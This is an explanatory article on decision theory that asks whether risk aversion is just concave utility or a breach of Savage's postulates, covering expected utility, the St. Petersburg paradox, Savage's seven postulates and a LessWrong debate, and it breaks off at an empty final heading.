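# Risk aversion: concave utility or a violation of Savage's postulates?

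## What does it mean to be risk averse under expected utility?

Risk aversion is a preference for a safe option over a risky one that pays as much or more on average. People who insure their houses usually show it. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so their customers give up some money on average for protection against a large loss. The concept belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents (people, firms, animals, machines) choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure of the outcomes. Economists normally explain risk aversion with *expected utility theory*. On this account, an agent may be cautious because it gets less out of each additional dollar than the one before, even if it doesn't dislike risk itself. That is enough to make an even bet for large stakes a bad one. Economists and philosophers have disputed since the 1950s whether all caution is of this kind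 and whether any other kind is a mistake.

A *lottery*, or gamble, is a list of outcomes with the probability of each. The term covers any option whose probabilities the agent knows or is willing to treat as known, such as a bet at roulette or an operation that has succeeded in 99% of similar patients. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. When the outcomes are amounts of something, the lottery's *expected value* is the sum of the amounts, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 or nothing on the toss of a fair coin has an expected value of $50. Early writers on probability took a gamble's expected value to be what it is worth.

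In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli raised a problem for valuing gambles at their expected value, which Gabriel Cramer of Geneva later simplified. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected value (½ × 1, then ¼ × 2, then ⅛ × 4), and there is no last toss, so the total is infinite. Yet any reasonable person would gladly sell Paul's chance for twenty ducats. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, translated in 1954), Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed to weigh each prize by its *utility*, meaning its worth to the person who gets it. He supposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what one already owns, which makes utility the logarithm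 of wealth. Paul's chance is then worth about three ducats to him if he owns ten, and about six if he owns a thousand. Cramer had reached the same idea ten years earlier, using a square root instead of a logarithm, and valued the game at a little under three ducats. The problem is called the *St. Petersburg paradox* because Daniel Bernoulli's paper appeared in the journal of the Petersburg academy. Neither function fully solves it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, unless utility has a ceiling, one can raise the prizes until their utility doubles at each toss, which makes the expected utility infinite.

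The idea of averaging utilities survived all the same. The *expected utility* (EU) of a lottery with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where u is the agent's utility function. An agent that maximises expected utility prefers one lottery to another exactly when this sum is higher.

### Where the utilities come from

Bernoulli assumed his utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a mathematician and an economist, showed in 1944 how to derive one from an agent's preferences among lotteries, provided that those preferences meet certain conditions, or axioms. In the version of Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the main four come to this:

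- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If it finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

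Continuity can look too strong to the many people who would deny that any chance of £10 could make up for a risk of death, however small. As Stefánsson remarks, the same people would cross the street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, and crossing carries a small risk of death. Independence is far more controversial, but it has intuitive appeal. If you prefer a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo, you should also prefer a coin toss between Rome and staying at home to a coin toss between Oslo and staying at home, since the tosses differ only in where you go if you travel.

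All four axioms rest on the assumption that only the overall probabilities matter, so a prize for three heads in a row is as good as the same prize for a single one-in-eight draw. Stefánsson lists this assumption as a fifth axiom. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a long game would violate it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if the agent can be seen as maximising the expectation of some utility function u. The function is unique except for its unit and zero point, which can be changed as they are when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Replacing u with a + bu, for any number a and any positive b, leaves every preference unchanged. A utility of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, but we can meaningfully say that the step from one outcome to a second is twice as large, in utility, as the step from the second to a third.

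The theorem is about representing preferences. The agent's preferences must match a ranking of options by expected utility, but the agent need not calculate anything or have anything in its head that corresponds to u.

### The paperclip agent

Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips, and its utility is the square root of the number it ends up with. Fractions of a paperclip count. It has none so far, and someone offers it a gamble with equal chances of 9 or 25 paperclips.

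The expected value of the gamble is ½ × 9 + ½ × 25 = 17 paperclips. Its expected utility is ½ × √9 + ½ × √25 = ½ × 3 + ½ × 5 = 4. The *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. Here it is 16 paperclips, because √16 = 4. The *risk premium* is the difference between the expected value and the certainty equivalent, 17 − 16 = 1. It is the most the agent would give up, on average, to avoid the risk.

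If the alternative is a sure 16.5 paperclips, the agent takes it, because √16.5 is about 4.06, which is more than the gamble's expected utility of 4. It gives up half a paperclip of expected value to avoid the risk. If the alternative is a sure 15.5, it gambles, because √15.5 is only about 3.94. It will give up at most one paperclip of expected value to avoid this gamble.

An observer who didn't know that the agent's utility function was the square root could work it out from the agent's choices. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so let 9 paperclips have utility 0 and 25 have utility 1. The utility of any amount in between is then the probability at which the agent is indifferent between getting that amount for sure and a gamble that gives 25 paperclips with that probability and 9 otherwise. For 16 paperclips this probability is ½, even though 16 is less than halfway from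 9 to 25. For 20.25 paperclips it is ¾. The observer can trace out the whole curve by repeating this for enough amounts.

The same procedure shows why a gamble's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities. Suppose the agent faces a fair coin toss between 16 and 20.25 paperclips. By independence, the agent does not mind if we replace the 16 with a half chance of 25 and the 20.25 with a three-quarter chance of 25, with 9 paperclips otherwise in each case. The result is a single gamble that pays 25 with probability ⅝, the average of ½ and ¾, and 9 otherwise. Those two chances are the utilities of 16 and 20.25, because an outcome's utility on this scale is its equivalent chance of the best prize.

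### Caution and curvature

*What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) gives a general definition on which an agent is risk averse with respect to a good if, for every amount g, the agent prefers g for sure to any genuine gamble whose expected value is g. A utility function is *concave* if each further unit of the good adds less utility than the one before. With a square-root utility function, for example, the first paperclip adds one unit of utility, and it takes three more paperclips to add another.

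For an agent that maximises expected utility, risk aversion over a good and concave utility for that good are the same property. That the second produces the first is a consequence of *Jensen's inequality*, which lecture notes from Princeton University, *Risk Aversion* (2009), derive in a few lines. Let m be the expected value of a gamble, and draw the tangent to the utility curve at m. A strictly concave curve lies below its tangent everywhere except at the point of contact, so for every outcome x other than m

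u(x) < u(m) + u′(m)(x − m),

where u′(m) is the slope of the curve at m. Now average both sides over the outcomes of the gamble. The last term vanishes, because deviations from a mean cancel out, and the result is that the expected utility of the gamble is less than u(m), the utility of getting the mean for sure. For the paperclip agent, 4 is less than √17, which is about 4.12.

The converse is shorter still. Suppose that an agent always prefers the mean for sure, and consider a gamble that pays x with probability p and y otherwise. The preference amounts to

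u(px + (1 − p)y) > pu(x) + (1 − p)u(y),

and this, required for all x, y and p, is the definition of strict concavity. A straight utility function goes with indifference to risk in the same way, and a convex one, which steepens as it rises, with a taste for it. Nor need the curve bend the same way throughout. Milton Friedman and Savage drew one in 1948 with both kinds of bend, to account for people who insure their homes and also visit casinos.

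The more sharply a concave utility function curves, the more cautious the agent is. Pratt (1964) showed in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* that the risk premium for a small gamble is approximately half the gamble's variance multiplied by −u″/u′, a measure of curvature that divides the rate at which the slope falls by the slope. With square-root utility, this ratio is 1/(2c) at a holding of c paperclips. The gamble between 9 and 25 has a variance of 64 and a mean of 17, so the formula gives a premium of about 0.94, close to the true value of 1 even though the gamble is not small. If the agent already owned 1,000 paperclips and stood to gain 9 or 25 more, its premium would be less than 0.02.

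Bernoulli worked out some practical consequences of this dependence on wealth. A merchant has goods at sea worth 10,000 rubles. Five ships in a hundred sink, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest insurance costs 800. With logarithmic utility, he should buy it if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles and otherwise go without. The insurer ought to have at least 14,243 rubles. If the merchant has less than the first amount and the insurer more than the second, the contract raises the expected utility of both, though neither has misjudged the odds.

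The definition depends on the units used to measure the good. Aumann (2016), in *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion*, imagines someone who would rather have an office at 40°F for certain than an even chance of 30°F or 60°F. The mean is 45°F, so by the usual test this person is risk averse, but it is hard to see why the test should use the Fahrenheit scale. Paperclips offer a more natural scale, since one can count them. Even so, an observer who recorded the square root of the agent's holdings would find no risk aversion. On that scale the gamble is an even chance of 3 or 5, with a mean of 4, and the agent finds it exactly as good as a sure 4.

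### Two meanings of "risk averse"

"Risk averse" can describe caution about amounts of a good or caution about utility itself, and much argument comes from people using it in different senses. The paperclip agent is cautious about paperclips but neutral about utility. Expected utility theory requires this neutrality, because it treats a gamble with an expected utility of 4 as exactly as good as a sure outcome with a utility of 4. An agent that was cautious about utility would strictly prefer the sure 16 paperclips to the gamble, even though both have an expected utility of 4, and would give up something to get them.

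To an economist this second attitude sounds like a contradiction in terms, because economists infer utility from choices among lotteries and don't treat it as a separate quantity that an agent could be cautious about. If an agent strictly prefers a sure 16 to an even chance of 9 or 25, the economist will conclude that the utility of 16 is above the midpoint between the utilities of 9 and 25, and that the square root was the wrong utility function. A logarithm would fit better, since it gives the gamble a certainty equivalent of 15 and so predicts the preference for 16. Any single choice of this kind can be explained in the same way, by changing the utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognized this themselves, and Stefánsson quotes their remark that a "specific utility of gambling" cannot be formulated without contradiction inside their theory.

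The reply is good as long as gambles are the only evidence about utility. Aumann instead considers how an agent trades one good off against another when nothing is uncertain. Under suitable conditions, these trade-offs yield a separate scale of value, and we can ask whether the agent is cautious about value on that scale. An agent can be cautious in this sense and still obey every axiom, because its choices among gambles still maximise the expectation of some function. Many philosophers want to separate value from caution in this way because they think, as Stefánsson and Bradley do, that explaining risk aversion by the curvature of utility conflates two different attitudes.

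A preference for sure outcomes can conflict with expected utility whatever the agent's utility function, and two choices can show this without an outside measure of value. Suppose an observer infers an agent's utilities only from its choices among gambles, with no sure outcome among the options. The agent is indifferent between a half chance of 16 paperclips and a gamble with a quarter chance of 9 and a quarter chance of 25, where it gets nothing if it fails to win. Under expected utility, the utility of 16 must then be exactly midway between those of 9 and 25. Now remove the chance of getting nothing, and suppose the agent strictly prefers 16 for sure to an even chance of 9 or 25. It has a *certainty preference*, meaning that it strictly prefers a sure outcome to a gamble of equal expected utility when its utilities are inferred from gambles alone. This second choice requires the utility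 of 16 to be above the midpoint, so no utility function, concave or otherwise, can fit both choices.

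## What do Savage's postulates require, and does a concave utility break any of them?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern lotteries with given probabilities. In most decisions, the agent has to judge the probabilities too, as when someone considers buying land before an election. The American statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such decisions in *Foundations of Statistics* (1954, second edition 1972). He set out seven conditions on preferences, which he called postulates, and proved that any agent that meets them behaves as if it had a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, and maximised expected utility. An agent whose choices fit no utility function, such as one with a certainty preference, must therefore violate at least one postulate, while an agent that is cautious because its utility function is concave violates none.

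### States, outcomes and acts

A *state* is one way the world might be, in all the respects that matter to the decision. Exactly one state is true, and the agent does not know which. An *event* is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains tomorrow. An *outcome* is anything the agent might end up with and care about. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Leaving your umbrella at home is an act that gives you a soaking in the states where it rains and a pleasant walk in the others. A sure outcome is an act that gives the same outcome in every state.

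Savage starts only from the agent's preferences between acts and derives probabilities and utilities from them. He thought it important that choices should reveal these preferences, at least in principle, without introspection. Indifference is hard to detect this way, because an agent that has to choose will choose something even if it doesn't care. He suggested adding a tiny bonus to one act and then to the other instead. If the agent chooses the act with the bonus both times, it was indifferent between the original acts. He admitted that the test is imperfect, since the tester must already know what counts as a bonus.

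The agent has to rank all possible acts, including many that nobody will ever offer it. *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation* (Schmeidler and Wakker, 1990) gives an example with three available acts, four outcomes and eight states. An act assigns one of the four outcomes to each state, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible acts, and 65,533 of them are purely hypothetical.

### The seven postulates

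- **P1.** The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- **P2.** The states in which two acts agree do not affect the preference between them.
- **P3.** Learning that an event has occurred does not change how the agent ranks outcomes, unless it had regarded the event as virtually impossible.
- **P4.** Which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
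- **P5.** There are two outcomes such that the agent prefers one to the other.
- **P6.** A strict preference between two acts survives any change of outcome confined to a sufficiently improbable event.
- **P7.** If every possible outcome of one act is at least as good as a second act, then the first act is at least as good as the second, and likewise with "at most as good".

Savage defends P3 against an apparent counterexample by treating outcomes as experiences rather than possessions. In the example, someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic prefers the bathing suit, but would switch on learning that the picnic will not be near water. For Savage, the outcomes are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim. News about the picnic site does not change how those compare.

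Savage illustrates P4 with a person who holds a brown egg and a white egg and wins a prize if the one they pick turns out to be good. If they would pick the brown egg when the prize is a dollar, they should not pick the white one when the prize is a penny. P5 only excludes agents that are indifferent to everything, and P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

### The sure-thing principle and P2

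Savage introduced P2 with a story about a businessman deciding whether to buy a piece of property. The businessman thinks the next presidential election matters to the purchase. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win. He concludes that he should buy, although he doesn't know who will win. This is the *sure-thing principle*, which states that if you would make the same choice whether you knew an event would occur or knew it would not, you should make that choice now. Apart from P1, Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily.

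The principle cannot serve as a postulate as it stands, because it depends on what the businessman would do if he *knew* something, and the theory has no concept of knowledge. Savage therefore sought to define a preference "given" an event in terms of ordinary preferences. A preference between acts f and g given an event should not depend on their outcomes in states outside the event. We can replace those outcomes with any others, as long as both acts get the same outcome in each of those states, and see which of the altered acts the agent prefers. This gives a definite answer only if the choice of shared outcomes doesn't affect the agent's preference, as P2 requires.

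Suppose an agent is about to draw a ball from an urn that contains red, blue and green balls, and consider four acts that pay in paperclips:

| Act | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 36 | 0 |
| g | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| f′ | 1 | 36 | 100 |
| g′ | 16 | 16 | 100 |

If the ball is green, f and g pay the same, and so do f′ and g′. If it is red or blue, f′ pays what f pays and g′ pays what g pays. P2 therefore requires an agent that prefers g to f to also prefer g′ to f′. This holds for any shared payment on green, including 16, which would make g a sure outcome. The choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953 violate P2 in the same kind of case, where the shared payment makes one option certain.

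P2 requires more than the businessman's reasoning, as Liu (2017) showed in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*. On Liu's reading, an agent prefers f to g given an event only if it keeps that preference whatever outcomes the two acts share in the other states. Under the sure-thing principle, an agent that prefers f to g both given the event and given its absence must prefer f overall. P2 implies this principle. Replacing f's outcomes with g's, first in the states where the event occurs and then in the rest, turns f into g. Neither step is an improvement, so by transitivity g is no better than f.

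The converse fails, because an agent can satisfy the sure-thing principle and still break P2. Liu's counterexample has one event and two outcomes, a and b. The agent strictly prefers getting either outcome for sure to either act that gives one outcome if the event occurs and the other if it does not. It breaks P2 because its preference between a and b if the event occurs depends on which of them it would get if the event did not occur. It does not break the sure-thing principle, which never applies because the agent has no preference given the event that holds regardless of what it would get otherwise. The example is somewhat artificial, since the agent also breaks P3. It would rather have the outcome it likes less for sure than an act that gives that outcome in one case and the better one in the other.

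Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, seem to reach the opposite result, that P2 is equivalent to a form of reasoning by cases. Suppose we divide the states into several events and choose a third act, h. For each event, we alter f and g so that both give h's outcomes everywhere outside it. If the agent likes the altered f at least as much as the altered g every time, it must like f at least as much as g. The two results are compatible because they treat h differently. Liu requires a preference given an event to hold for every h, whereas Baccelli and Hartmann require it for only one h. Their condition therefore applies in more cases, which makes it a stronger constraint on the agent, equivalent to P2.

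P2 thus combines the businessman's reasoning by cases with the idea that an agent's preference given an event does not depend on what it would have got if the event had not occurred. Someone who thinks that what might have happened can affect the value of what does happen could accept the reasoning by cases and reject the second idea. An agent can also respect P2 for some events and not for others. Denti and Pomatto (2024), in *On the events satisfying the sure-thing principle*, show that under mild conditions, if P2 holds for two events and their complements, it also holds for the two events' union and intersection.

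Savage meant the sure-thing principle to support P3 and P7 as well as P2, although most decision theorists now use the name for P2 alone. Baccelli and Hartmann show that P3 too is equivalent to a dominance condition. If f gives at least as good an outcome as g in every case, the agent must like f at least as much, and if f is also strictly better in some case the agent considers possible, the agent must strictly prefer f. Given P2, a much weaker condition is enough for Savage's theorem, roughly that the agent prefers f to g when the worst outcome of f is at least as good as the best outcome of g. Hardly anyone would dispute that condition, so P2 contains most of what is controversial in the sure-thing principle.

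### From preferences to probabilities and utilities

Savage first derives a ranking of events by likelihood. If an agent would rather win a prize when event A occurs than win the same prize when event B occurs, it considers A more likely. P5 guarantees that some prize is worth winning, and P4 that the ranking doesn't depend on which prize we use. P2 makes the ranking behave like a ranking of probabilities. For example, if the agent considers red more likely than blue, it must also consider "red or green" more likely than "blue or green", because the two bets win the same prize on green.

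P6 turns the ranking into numbers. Suppose you would rather stake a prize on C than on B. Tossing a coin n times can produce 2ⁿ sequences of heads and tails, more than a million if n is 20. Savage argued that, with a suitable coin (not necessarily a fair one) and enough tosses, you would still rather bet on C even if the bet on B also paid out on one of these sequences, whichever one it was.

P6 extends this from bets to all acts. Suppose the agent prefers h to g. For any outcome, however good or bad, P6 requires that we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that the agent still prefers h to g if we replace what either act gives on any one of them with that outcome.

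It follows that, for any number n, one can divide the states into n equally likely parts. With a thousand parts, if the agent considers an event more likely than 333 of them combined but less likely than 334, the agent's probability for the event lies between 0.333 and 0.334. Finer divisions narrow this range, and Savage proved that only one assignment of probabilities matches the agent's ranking of events. These probabilities are personal, so two agents can satisfy every postulate and still disagree about the chance of rain.

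Savage derived utility last. He proved that an agent that satisfies the postulates is indifferent between any two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so we can treat an act with finitely many outcomes as a lottery. He then derived independence and continuity for these lotteries, mainly from P2 and P6. With these, he could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof to obtain a utility function, unique except for its unit and zero point. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

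### Why concave utility satisfies P2

Savage's theorem runs from the postulates to expected utility. To see whether concave utility breaks a postulate, we have to go the other way and start with an agent that maximises expected utility. Let f and g be acts that agree outside some event E, and let P(s) be the agent's probability for state s. Then

EU(f) − EU(g) = Σ P(s)[u(f(s)) − u(g(s))],

where the sum runs over all states. In every state outside E, f(s) and g(s) are the same outcome, so the bracket is zero and only the states in E contribute. Now change the shared outcomes outside E. The brackets there are still zero, and the ones inside E have not changed. The difference in expected utility is therefore the same as before, and so is the preference, as P2 requires. With infinitely many states an integral replaces the sum, and the same terms cancel.

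The proof works for a utility function of any shape. In the urn example, suppose that the three colours are equally likely. For the paperclip agent, whose utility is the square root of the number of paperclips, f has an expected utility of (1 + 6 + 0)/3 = 7/3 and g has (4 + 4 + 0)/3 = 8/3, so it prefers g. If green yields 100 paperclips instead, both expected utilities rise by 10/3, to 17/3 for f′ and 18/3 for g′, and the agent prefers g′ by the same margin. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips prefers f to g, by 37/3 to 32/3, and f′ to g′, by 137/3 to 132/3. The two agents disagree about the risk on red and blue, but both satisfy P2.

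The proof requires each state's contribution to depend only on its probability and its outcome. If a state instead got more weight when its outcome was among the worst the act could give, raising the payment on green could change the weights of red and blue, and the terms might no longer cancel.

The other postulates are easy to check:

- P1 holds because expected utilities are numbers, and numbers have an order.
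- For P3, replacing outcome y with outcome x on an event E changes an act's expected utility by P(E)[u(x) − u(y)]. If P(E) is positive, this has the same sign as u(x) − u(y).
- For P4, betting on A instead of B, with x as the prize and y otherwise, changes expected utility by [P(A) − P(B)][u(x) − u(y)]. If x is better than y, only the probabilities determine the sign.
- P7 holds because an average cannot lie below every lower limit on the numbers averaged, or above every upper limit.

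As Schmeidler and Wakker point out, P5 and P6 are the only postulates that expected utility does not imply. P5 fails if the agent values all outcomes equally, and P6 fails if there are too few states. If one can divide the states finely enough, P6 holds, at least for acts with finitely many outcomes, because changing an act's outcomes on an event of probability p changes its expected utility by at most p times the largest gap in utility between the outcomes involved. Whether the utility is concave makes no difference to either postulate.

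The postulates don't give any reason for utility to be concave either. Savage's outcomes can be anything, including a holiday or getting soaked, and his postulates contain no notion of one more unit of a good. Someone who refuses every fair bet and someone who seeks them out can both satisfy the postulates, and the theorem gives each of them a utility function that fits their choices.

Savage's seven postulates together imply one restriction on utility, which is that it must have an upper and a lower limit. Savage reported in the second edition that he and the mathematician Peter Fishburn had discovered this. If there is no limit to the number of paperclips an agent might get, the full theory therefore rules out square-root and linear utility, which both grow without limit. Unbounded utility also gives rise to the St. Petersburg paradox. Bounded utility need not be concave, because a curve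 can bend both ways before it levels off. The restriction disappears if the supply of paperclips is limited, or if we consider only acts with finitely many outcomes.

### Which preferences go with concave utility?

The usual definition of risk aversion compares a gamble with its expected value. This is inconvenient in Savage's setting, because an observer must work out the agent's probabilities before calculating the expected value. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (Principi, Wakker and Wang, 2024) discusses a test that doesn't require those probabilities. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two acts, X and Y. A *mixture* of them pays, in each state, a weighted average of what X and Y pay in that state. The agent has *convex preferences* if it always likes such a mixture at least as much as X. Under expected utility, this is equivalent to having a concave utility function, provided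 utility is continuous and at least one event has a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the paperclip agent thinks the chance of rain is one third. X pays 16 paperclips if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, and Y pays 4 if it rains and 9 if it doesn't. Both have an expected utility of 8/3, or about 2.67. An equal mixture pays 10 if it rains and 6.5 if it doesn't, which has an expected utility of about 2.75, so the agent prefers the mixture. An observer can see that the agent is being cautious without knowing what probability it assigns to rain.

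One half of the equivalence is easy to prove. If u is concave, then in every state the utility of the averaged payment is at least the average of the two utilities. The expected utility of the mixture is therefore at least the average of the expected utilities of X and Y, which are equal. The other half is harder, but Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans proved in 1982 that the equivalence holds for ordinary quantities of goods. Principi and colleagues extended it to other outcomes that can be mixed. They also showed that an agent that passes the test for all pairs of acts that hedge each other passes it for every pair. X and Y hedge each other because one pays more when it rains and the other pays more when it doesn't.

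Savage's postulates do not require convex preferences. An agent with a convex utility function lacks such preferences and still satisfies P1 to P7. The test also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Agents that do not can still prefer mixtures, for example because they dislike bets with unclear probabilities, so a preference for mixtures does not show that an agent satisfies P2.

### Norms and structural assumptions

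One can read the postulates as a rough prediction of how people choose, or as a standard of consistency. Savage cared mainly about the second reading, and compared the postulates with logic. He wrote that he used them "to police my own decisions for consistency". He could not refute someone who preferred to follow their own taste even where it violated the postulates, and could only report his own experience. When he noticed that he had preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much as he did on finding a contradiction in his beliefs, and he found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences.

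P6 is different because it is partly an assumption about the world. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, observe that if utility is not constant, P1 to P5 are necessary for expected utility, but P6 is not. They call P6 a richness condition, and it rules out any finite set of states. Imagine an agent that maximises expected utility and whose only uncertainty is about one roll of a fair die. It would rather bet on "two or three" than on "one". However we divide the six states into events, one event must include rolling a four. If we add that event to the bet on "one", the bet becomes at least as likely to win as the bet on "two or three". The agent then no longer strictly prefers "two or three", so it violates P6. The violation is due to the small number of states rather than a mistake by the agent, and adding a long series of coin tosses to the description of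 the world would supply the missing states.

Abdellaoui and Wakker replace P6 with two weaker conditions. The first rules out an infinite series of mutually exclusive, equally likely events that the agent considers possible. Anyone whose beliefs follow probabilities satisfies it. The second applies when improving an outcome throughout an event would turn the worse of two acts into the better one. It requires that improving the outcome on some part of the event would make the two acts equally good. Bets on the die satisfy both conditions, at least if the only outcomes are winning and losing.

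P6 also restricts the agent's preferences, however many states there are. As under von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, no outcome may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. An agent that gives certainty a special value, which even the smallest risk destroys, also reacts sharply to tiny probabilities. Whether it violates P6 depends on this restriction on preferences.

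## Does preferring certainty at equal expected utility contradict the postulates?

An agent that prefers certainty at equal expected utility must violate at least one of Savage's postulates, but this doesn't settle which one it violates or how many of its choices an observer must see to be sure. One argument uses only a single preference and continuity. A user named dvasya proposed it on the internet forum LessWrong in 2012, and another user, kilobug (2012), replied at length in *Is risk aversion really irrational ?* The argument fails as stated, but a version with two choices succeeds.

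### The argument from continuity

Dvasya was answering people who held that risk aversion is the same thing as concave utility. Their example was the paperclip agent. Dvasya agreed that it is rational, and imagined a second agent with the same square-root utility and a small extra trait. The argument about the second agent runs as follows:

1. The agent strictly prefers a sure 16 paperclips to an even chance of 9 or 25, although both have an expected utility of 4.
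2. By continuity, it still prefers the sure 16 if the chance of 25 rises slightly, from ½ to ½ + δ, and the chance of 9 falls by the same amount.
3. The improved gamble has an expected utility of 3(½ − δ) + 5(½ + δ) = 4 + 2δ. By refusing it, the agent gives up 2δ of expected utility.
4. Replacing the square root with another utility function does not help, because the same problem comes back.
5. A risk-averse agent therefore cannot be rational, although an agent with a concave utility function can.

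If the agent would give up as much as 0.05 of expected utility for a sure outcome, it keeps choosing the sure 16 until the chance of 25 reaches 52.5%. It would also accept a sure 15.7 paperclips in place of the original gamble, where the ordinary paperclip agent would require at least 16. Dvasya considered this a genuine bias because someone could exploit it to take utility, not just paperclips, from the agent.

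The second step needs a postulate, and dvasya cited Savage's fourth. In Savage's own numbering, that is P4, which concerns the prizes in bets on events and implies nothing about slightly improved gambles. The number probably comes from *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox*, an earlier post on the same forum. That post covers only bets that one either wins or loses, so it needs just four rules, and the fourth is a version of P6. The post describes this rule as a willingness to pay a premium for your choice, which is very close to how dvasya used it.

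P6 justifies the step. Since the agent strictly prefers the sure 16, we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that the agent would still prefer the 16 if the gamble paid 25 throughout that event. The states in which the gamble pays 9 have a total probability of ½, so at least one of these events must overlap them with some positive probability δ. Paying 25 instead of 9 on that overlap raises the chance of 25 to ½ + δ, and the agent still prefers the 16.

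P4 alone would not rule out a certainty preference. *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox* explains that an agent can have subjective probabilities without maximising expected utility. The agent can assign probabilities to events in the ordinary way and always bet on the likelier one, but value more complicated gambles by a rule other than expected utility.

So the second step is sound once we correct the number, but it is harmless, since any agent that satisfies P6 has some slack in each of its strict preferences. One of dvasya's commenters applied the same step to the ordinary paperclip agent. That agent prefers a sure 16.5 to an even chance of 9 or 25, and it still does if the prizes rise to 9.4 and 25.4, by an expected utility of 4.06 to 4.05. By refusing the better gamble, it gives up 0.9 paperclips on average but no utility. The second agent looks worse because the third step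 uses the square root to measure what it loses.

### Trying another utility function

Nobody has shown that the square root is the second agent's utility function. A logarithm would also explain the preference for the sure 16, and an agent with logarithmic utility keeps that preference until the chance of 25 reaches about 56%. If the chance is 55%, an observer who assumes square-root utility will calculate that the gamble is worth 4.1 and that the agent has given up 0.1 in expected utility by refusing it. But an agent with logarithmic utility maximises its expected utility by taking the sure 16, and it satisfies all the postulates relevant to such choices.

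Another commenter suggested a tiny change to the function, raising the number of paperclips to the power of 0.499 instead of 0.5. The gamble's certainty equivalent then falls to about 15.998, so the agent strictly prefers a certain 16. A single strict preference therefore refutes only the utility function that the observer had assumed. The further preferences that continuity adds also refute only that function. They imply that the agent would switch to the gamble at some chance of winning 25 greater than ½, and any such switching point fits some utility function.

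Dvasya anticipated this objection and tried to answer it in the fourth step. Suppose we find a new continuous function u′ under which the sure 16 has higher expected utility than the original gamble. The agent is not infinitely cautious, so it will prefer the gamble if both prizes rise by enough. Some smaller increase must therefore give the gamble exactly the same expected utility under u′ as the sure 16. But dvasya reasoned that the agent, being risk averse, will still prefer the sure 16 at equal expected utility, so u′ fails in the same way as the square root.

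With logarithmic utility, the increase is about 0.89, which makes the gamble an even chance of 9.89 or 25.89. The logarithmic agent is indifferent between this gamble and the sure 16. It would have to prefer the 16 only if we defined a risk-averse agent as one that prefers certainty at equal expected utility under every function anyone might propose. This condition is much stronger than the preference in the first step, and no agent that satisfies continuity could meet it here. If such an agent switches from the sure 16 to the gamble as the prizes improve, it is indifferent at some point. We can choose a function that gives the two options equal expected utility at exactly that point, where the agent does not prefer certainty.

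The fourth step would succeed if we had independent evidence that the new utility function was wrong, but we would need other kinds of choices to get it. Choices between a sure 16 and increasingly good gambles on two prizes give us only one switching point, and we can find a utility function that fits it.

### Is the conclusion true by definition?

Some of dvasya's readers objected that the argument was circular. One pointed out that dvasya had defined a risk-averse agent as one that does not maximise expected utility, while "rational" on that forum meant maximising expected utility, so risk-averse agents were irrational by definition. The reader added the economists' usual point that we can observe aversion to risk over paperclips or dollars, but aversion to risk over utility makes no sense.

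Another reader defended dvasya, saying that every valid conclusion follows from its premises and that this one was worth spelling out because people were still arguing about it. The critic replied that this missed the complaint, which was that the conclusion was itself one of the premises.

A similar exchange took place under kilobug's reply. A reader, Vaniver, argued that when an agent turns down the option with the higher expected utility, the error is in the observer's measurement of its utility rather than in the agent's choice, since utility is by definition "the thing you are risk neutral with respect to". Another reader, Faber, answered that there may be utility functions for which the utility of a bet is not the average of the utilities of its outcomes.

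The critics are right about dvasya's version. If we always test for risk aversion relative to the latest proposed function, we can't learn anything about the agent from the argument. Vaniver's definition has a problem too. It makes utility a function whose average the agent maximises, but whether such a function exists depends on the agent's preferences, not on what we mean by "utility". If we find that no function fits an agent's choices, we can't keep explaining its behaviour by saying that we measured its utility wrongly.

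A better argument should therefore derive a contradiction from the preferences themselves. Aumann looked for a definition of ordinary risk aversion that used only an agent's preference order. Something similar is possible for certainty preference, because P2 is stated in terms of acts and outcomes, not utility. "Irrational" then means "in conflict with the postulates". One can still ask why an agent should obey the postulates, but the claim that an agent who prefers certainty violates them is no longer true by definition.

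### Fixing utility with gambles only

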